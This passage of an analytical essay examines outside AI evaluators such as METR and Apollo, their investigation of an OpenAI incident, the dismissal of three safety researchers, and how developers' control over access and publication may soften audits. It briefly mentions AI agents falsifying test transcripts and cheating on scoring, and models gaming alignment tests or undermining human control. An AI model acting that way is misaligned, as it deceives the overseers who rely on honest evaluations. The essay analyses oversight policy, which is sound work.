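In OpenAI's defence, it had no obligation to give outsiders access. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while still conducting its own investigation, and Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They had an interest in praising it because they want more invitations. But if they had walked out, the public would have had only OpenAI's version, with no mention of the 700 agents or the falsified transcripts.

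Both sides have a point, because "independent" can describe the conclusions or the investigation. The investigators reached their own conclusions, several of them unwelcome to OpenAI, but they didn't decide what to investigate. A company could fairly call the conclusions independent if it said just as clearly that the investigators hadn't chosen the scope, which would have taken one sentence in the blog post.

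### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on October 1, within weeks of OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators wider access. The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

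OpenAI has explained the dismissals consistently but in little detail. It first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons for saying little about a dismissal, so the lack of detail isn't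 a sign that OpenAI's case is weak.

The researchers gave their side on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

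Each of them also posted a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

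The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told METR something he shouldn't have. The two sides clearly disagree about whether he and the others could have known where the limit was. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and the subtitle of their letter calls for clear operating procedures.

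The written rules that applied in August and the messages OpenAI objected to aren't public, though they would do much to settle this. OpenAI also hasn't publicly identified the information involved or who received it. It isn't known whether METR received anything outside its agreement, or whether the alleged violations were connected to the Hugging Face investigation. The reason Wang says she was given doesn't involve METR, so the three cases may not share a cause.

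The public positions had not visibly changed by October 23, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators and cited OpenAI's October 9 statement as the company's position.

### What the dismissals could do to later investigations

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and depended on employees to tell them what data existed and how OpenAI had selected what they received. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming.

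An employee who has seen a security guard escort METR's contact out of the building may be less forthcoming next time, perhaps answering only the question asked and not mentioning a second dataset. Outsiders would then find less, which lowers *p*, the chance of an adverse finding, even if OpenAI redacted nothing. A redaction statement wouldn't reveal this, because investigators can't report the removal of information they never received.

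This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If the three broke a clear rule, their colleagues would need to know which one to be sure of following it. OpenAI could publish rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, or at least circulate them internally, without revealing anything about the individual cases.

### Did the handling embarrass OpenAI more than the findings?

Among people who follow AI safety, the August report probably did more damage than the dismissals, because it contained so much that was new and alarming about the models. The dismissals may well have done more damage with the wider public, because anyone can understand that a company fired safety researchers who had been investigating its worst incident. Readers can't see why the falsified transcripts matter unless they understand how the test worked and what the agents believed about its scoring. Forlini's headline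 linked the firings to the investigation, although OpenAI had not. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News introduced METR to general readers as the evaluator involved in Korbak's firing, which he said was for talking to METR in the wrong way.

The break-in embarrassed OpenAI more than the report or the dismissals did, and OpenAI would have had to deal with it even if no outsiders had investigated. A fair comparison would set the extra harm from the report against the extra harm from the dismissals, but nobody has measured either. The dismissals might also have made news without the METR connection, since disputes over safety staff at OpenAI tend to attract attention.

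OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report and had weeks to prepare its own, but it had no such control over a letter from three former employees, who chose its title and when to publish it. Such stories can also hurt evaluators. Early reports that sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety group could make other developers more nervous about METR, whether or not METR received anything it shouldn't have.

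## Evaluators' dependence on access, and proposals to reduce it

A developer can influence a report without seeing a draft or having any right to change it. The evaluator knows that the developer will soon have another model and will choose who tests it. If the developer might not choose the evaluator again after a blunt report, the evaluator has a reason to write a gentler one.

Softening a report has a cost too, because readers who find out will trust the evaluator less. An evaluator that cares only about its own interests would soften a report when

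extra chance of losing access × value of that access > expected cost of softening

Suppose future access is worth 100 to the evaluator, a blunt report raises the chance of losing it by ten percentage points, and softening the report carries an expected loss of 15. The expected loss from bluntness is then 10, so the evaluator stays blunt. If the evaluator depends so heavily on this developer that access is worth 200, the expected loss from bluntness rises to 20, and the evaluator does better by softening the report.

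Developers' choice of evaluators can also make published reports milder on average, even if no evaluator softens its own. If companies tend to invite back evaluators whose reports they find acceptable, lenient evaluators will get more of the work.

There is little direct evidence of how dependence on access affects AI evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that worry about future invitations had affected some of their drafting. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on November 16, 2026, less than twelve weeks after the investigators' report came out, so one very embarrassing report did not get METR excluded. Nobody outside the companies knows which other evaluators they considered and rejected.

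### What METR's rules on money cover

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid industry money. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office.

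METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR still uses a lot of free model access from developers, but it could probably pay for most of its ordinary use if it had to. Even the access used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of the pledges METR raised over six months in 2026. However much money it raises, METR still depends on developers for unreleased models, training records and conversations with their engineers, and developers can stop providing these.

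Other evaluators also have commercial ties. Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher, so a developer it tests could also become a customer. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four organisations OpenAI chose for its pilot of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned down the offer because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. He leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives from that, and thinks its part of the pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

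### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories that tested what would happen if factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

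The old system continued for the control group. For the 233 factories in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

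Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

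The trial is strong evidence that the way a firm hires its auditor can corrupt the audit. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because the researchers also changed the auditors' pay and checked their work.

There are good reasons to expect AI evaluators to be less dishonest than the Gujarati auditors, who sold a cheap, routine document that few people would ever check. METR doesn't take the developer's money, and its reputation is most of what it has to offer. Its readers include specialists who can rerun some of its tests once a model is on sale.

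AI evaluation also lacks some of the conditions that made the reform work. The factories couldn't refuse an audit, but a developer who dislikes the auditor it draws can decline to take part. Pollution has a legal limit and an instrument to measure it, so the researchers could prove that a reading was false. Nobody could have proved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol false, because it depended on how METR scored the cheating. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could choose the more favorable of two defensible methods without writing anything untrue.

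### Drug studies and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors.

Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as independent studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

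Standard checks of method didn't explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to compare with, what dose of it to use, and which results to publish.

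Anthropic chose the questions for METR's reviews of its risk reports, and OpenAI chose the dates that the Hugging Face investigators could examine. Careful work within a narrow scope can still give readers too favourable a picture, so the quality of an AI evaluator's tests is not enough to judge it by. A report's conclusions may also be more favourable than its results if it describes serious faults but agrees that the risk is low, though METR usually gives reasons for its verdict that readers can assess.

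The drug figures probably overstate the danger for an evaluator like METR. A drug company often designs and runs the study and owns the data, while METR does its own tests with donors' money. The studies in the review were also not randomly assigned to sponsors. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

### The promises of September 2026

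In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

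Evaluators had been asking for something like this. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Checking whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model, for instance, requires looking inside the company.

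*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that outside experts responded within days with a letter that set conditions for embedding evaluators. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter.

Deeper access makes an evaluator more dependent. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but an embedded team that loses its access loses nearly everything it was working on. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". Gyges thought METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had at any time.

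Amodei had compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges objected that METR is nothing like a government regulator, which is right, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. The comparison also fits poorly on publication. American bank supervisors generally keep their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its main power is the right to publish.

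Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. These may have been opening positions, since the same people said the talks were changing quickly.

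### Who may stop publication?

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. It wrote that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. Boero reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

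METR's November report on Anthropic's research gave the main conclusions without most of the best evidence. METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Under the terms of the Sol test five months earlier, OpenAI could have blocked publication of the conclusions themselves.

This benefits the public because an adverse conclusion now comes out even if the developer objects. However, a developer can dispute a conclusion much more easily when it is published without evidence, since outsiders can't check who is right. Readers have to decide whether to trust METR, and the developer may be content with that if enough of them don't.

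Under one of the four agreements OpenAI signed on November 16, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

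The agreement treats conversations with staff differently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said.

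There is a decent case for this rule, since employees can be wrong or out of date and Apollo would look foolish if it published gossip. But some of the most important facts about a company may not be written down anywhere, and OpenAI's staff may already be more careful about what they tell outsiders because the company dismissed METR's former contact.

Mowshowitz criticised the limited access but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. In its part of the pilot, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI's agreement limits the first phase to that run.

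Neither company gave up the choice of evaluator. Several policy groups want to change that.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

In September 2026, two authors at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a federal clearinghouse that would do for AI roughly what the researchers did in Gujarat. Their paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, recommends that the clearinghouse accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and fund the system through industry fees. A developer could then no longer punish a harsh auditor by hiring someone else. In the inequality above, the extra chance of losing access after a blunt report would fall close to zero.

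The opt-in fees are a serious weakness, however, because a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave the scheme. If only four or five large companies paid in, each departure would noticeably shrink the budget, and the clearinghouse might become reluctant to upset them. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory or a condition of something developers want, such as government contracts.

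Government oversight also makes evaluators dependent on the government. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence, so it wants private auditors to do the testing. But the clearinghouse would still answer to the government. A president in a public dispute with a developer, as Trump was with Anthropic in early 2026, might try to influence who audits that developer.

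None of the proposal's four main recommendations is a rule on publication, and assigning auditors neutrally doesn't by itself give them a right to publish. A randomly chosen auditor could find that a model deceives its users but be bound by a contract that lets the developer remove the evidence. This wasn't a problem in Gujarat, because the audits went to a regulator that could act on them.

According to CIO Dive, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, in September 2026. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first of their kind in the country.

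The registry is closer to American financial auditing than to the Gujarat reform. An accounting firm has to register with an oversight board, but the company still picks the firm and pays it. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed AB 1405 in 2025, the bill set minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct, and protected whistleblowers in certain cases. It did not require any audits or prescribe how auditors should do them.

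Confidentiality rules could hinder publication. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an automated summary of the bill's text as of March 2026, lists bans on conflicts of interest and on unauthorised disclosure of information. If authorisation must come from the client, a registered auditor would need the developer's permission to publish, much as METR needed OpenAI's for its report on Sol. The whistleblower protection might then be the only way around a refusal.

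Business groups opposed the bill for the opposite reason. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called it premature and said it would require audits before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. The two accounts of whether audits would be mandatory are hard to reconcile, though they may concern different versions of the bill.

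The table applies the same two questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who may stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI, for conclusions that depend on non-public information |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody for the main conclusions, Anthropic for the evidence |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can seek to remove confidential evidence and can decline to confirm what staff said |
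| The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Open |
| California's AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Perhaps the developer, depending on who authorises disclosure |

European rules do little yet to make access a right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't specify what this means, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A more exact rule would help evaluators who now have to ask for access as a favour.

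### Are the evaluators too close to one another?

Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than about their dependence on developers. Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Some of METR's donors, such as Longview Philanthropy, have roots in the movement, while others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, do not.

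If this shared outlook biases evaluators at all, it probably makes them more alarmed about AI, while dependence on access pushes them to be gentler with particular companies. These biases can't be relied on to cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient with the developer that gives it access.

The personal ties are also close. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, because the profession would generally consider it a conflict of interest to audit someone you had lived with or dated.

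AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. They have a point, since someone unfamiliar with the technology would miss a lot. But that is a better reason to train more evaluators than to ignore the conflicts of interest.

Bringing in larger firms would dilute the movement's influence without removing commercial conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also taken on Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it helps clients adopt AI, including Claude, so it has some interest in those clients feeling comfortable with the technology.

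### Immature tests

Independence would be worth less if the tests were poor. Brookings, a think tank, raised this objection in the title of its article on the new commitments, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Access lets evaluators collect evidence, but they also need to know what to measure.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, surveyed the year's proposals in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) and found that it remains notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance. They don't record, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

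The problem is worst for the risk METR studies most, which is that a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

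Cotra's argument raises a problem for the agreements described above, because it implies that outsiders need the evidence to make sense of an AI evaluator's verdict. When an accountant says that a company's books are in order, people who know the standards understand roughly what that means, but an AI evaluator's verdict depends much more on judgement. Anthropic's agreement with METR protects the verdict but lets the company remove the evidence. If evaluators can't show one another how they reached their conclusions, it will also take longer to develop the standards that would make a verdict meaningful on its own.

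Legislators can make this worse by requiring audits before anyone knows what a good audit looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warned that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cited a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A developer with a certificate from such an audit could point to it after something went wrong.

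### Secrets worth protecting

Developers have some secrets that the public doesn't need to know. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that disclosing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had minor objections to the labels, noting that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

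Evaluators can also have secrets stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry that future attackers might steal its training data from an evaluator.

Evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from developers. If a developer learns the questions, it can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score will then mean very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable system has to protect both parties' privacy. An evaluator that works on the developer's computers, watched by the developer's staff, may find it difficult to keep its questions secret.

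Sometimes an evaluator's finding is itself confidential company information, as with the speed of Anthropic's research in METR's November report. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Some precautions against leaks could increase the evaluators' dependence. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it harder for other staff to speak freely. The bar on simultaneous work would prevent a team from carrying one company's methods to its rival, but would leave the team with only one source of access. In the earlier example, that could raise the value of access from 100 to 200, at which point the evaluator would gain by softening the report.

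A better precaution would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, read the full evidence and say publicly whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports, but nobody has done it for METR's. The November report would have been a good candidate because most of its best evidence was missing.
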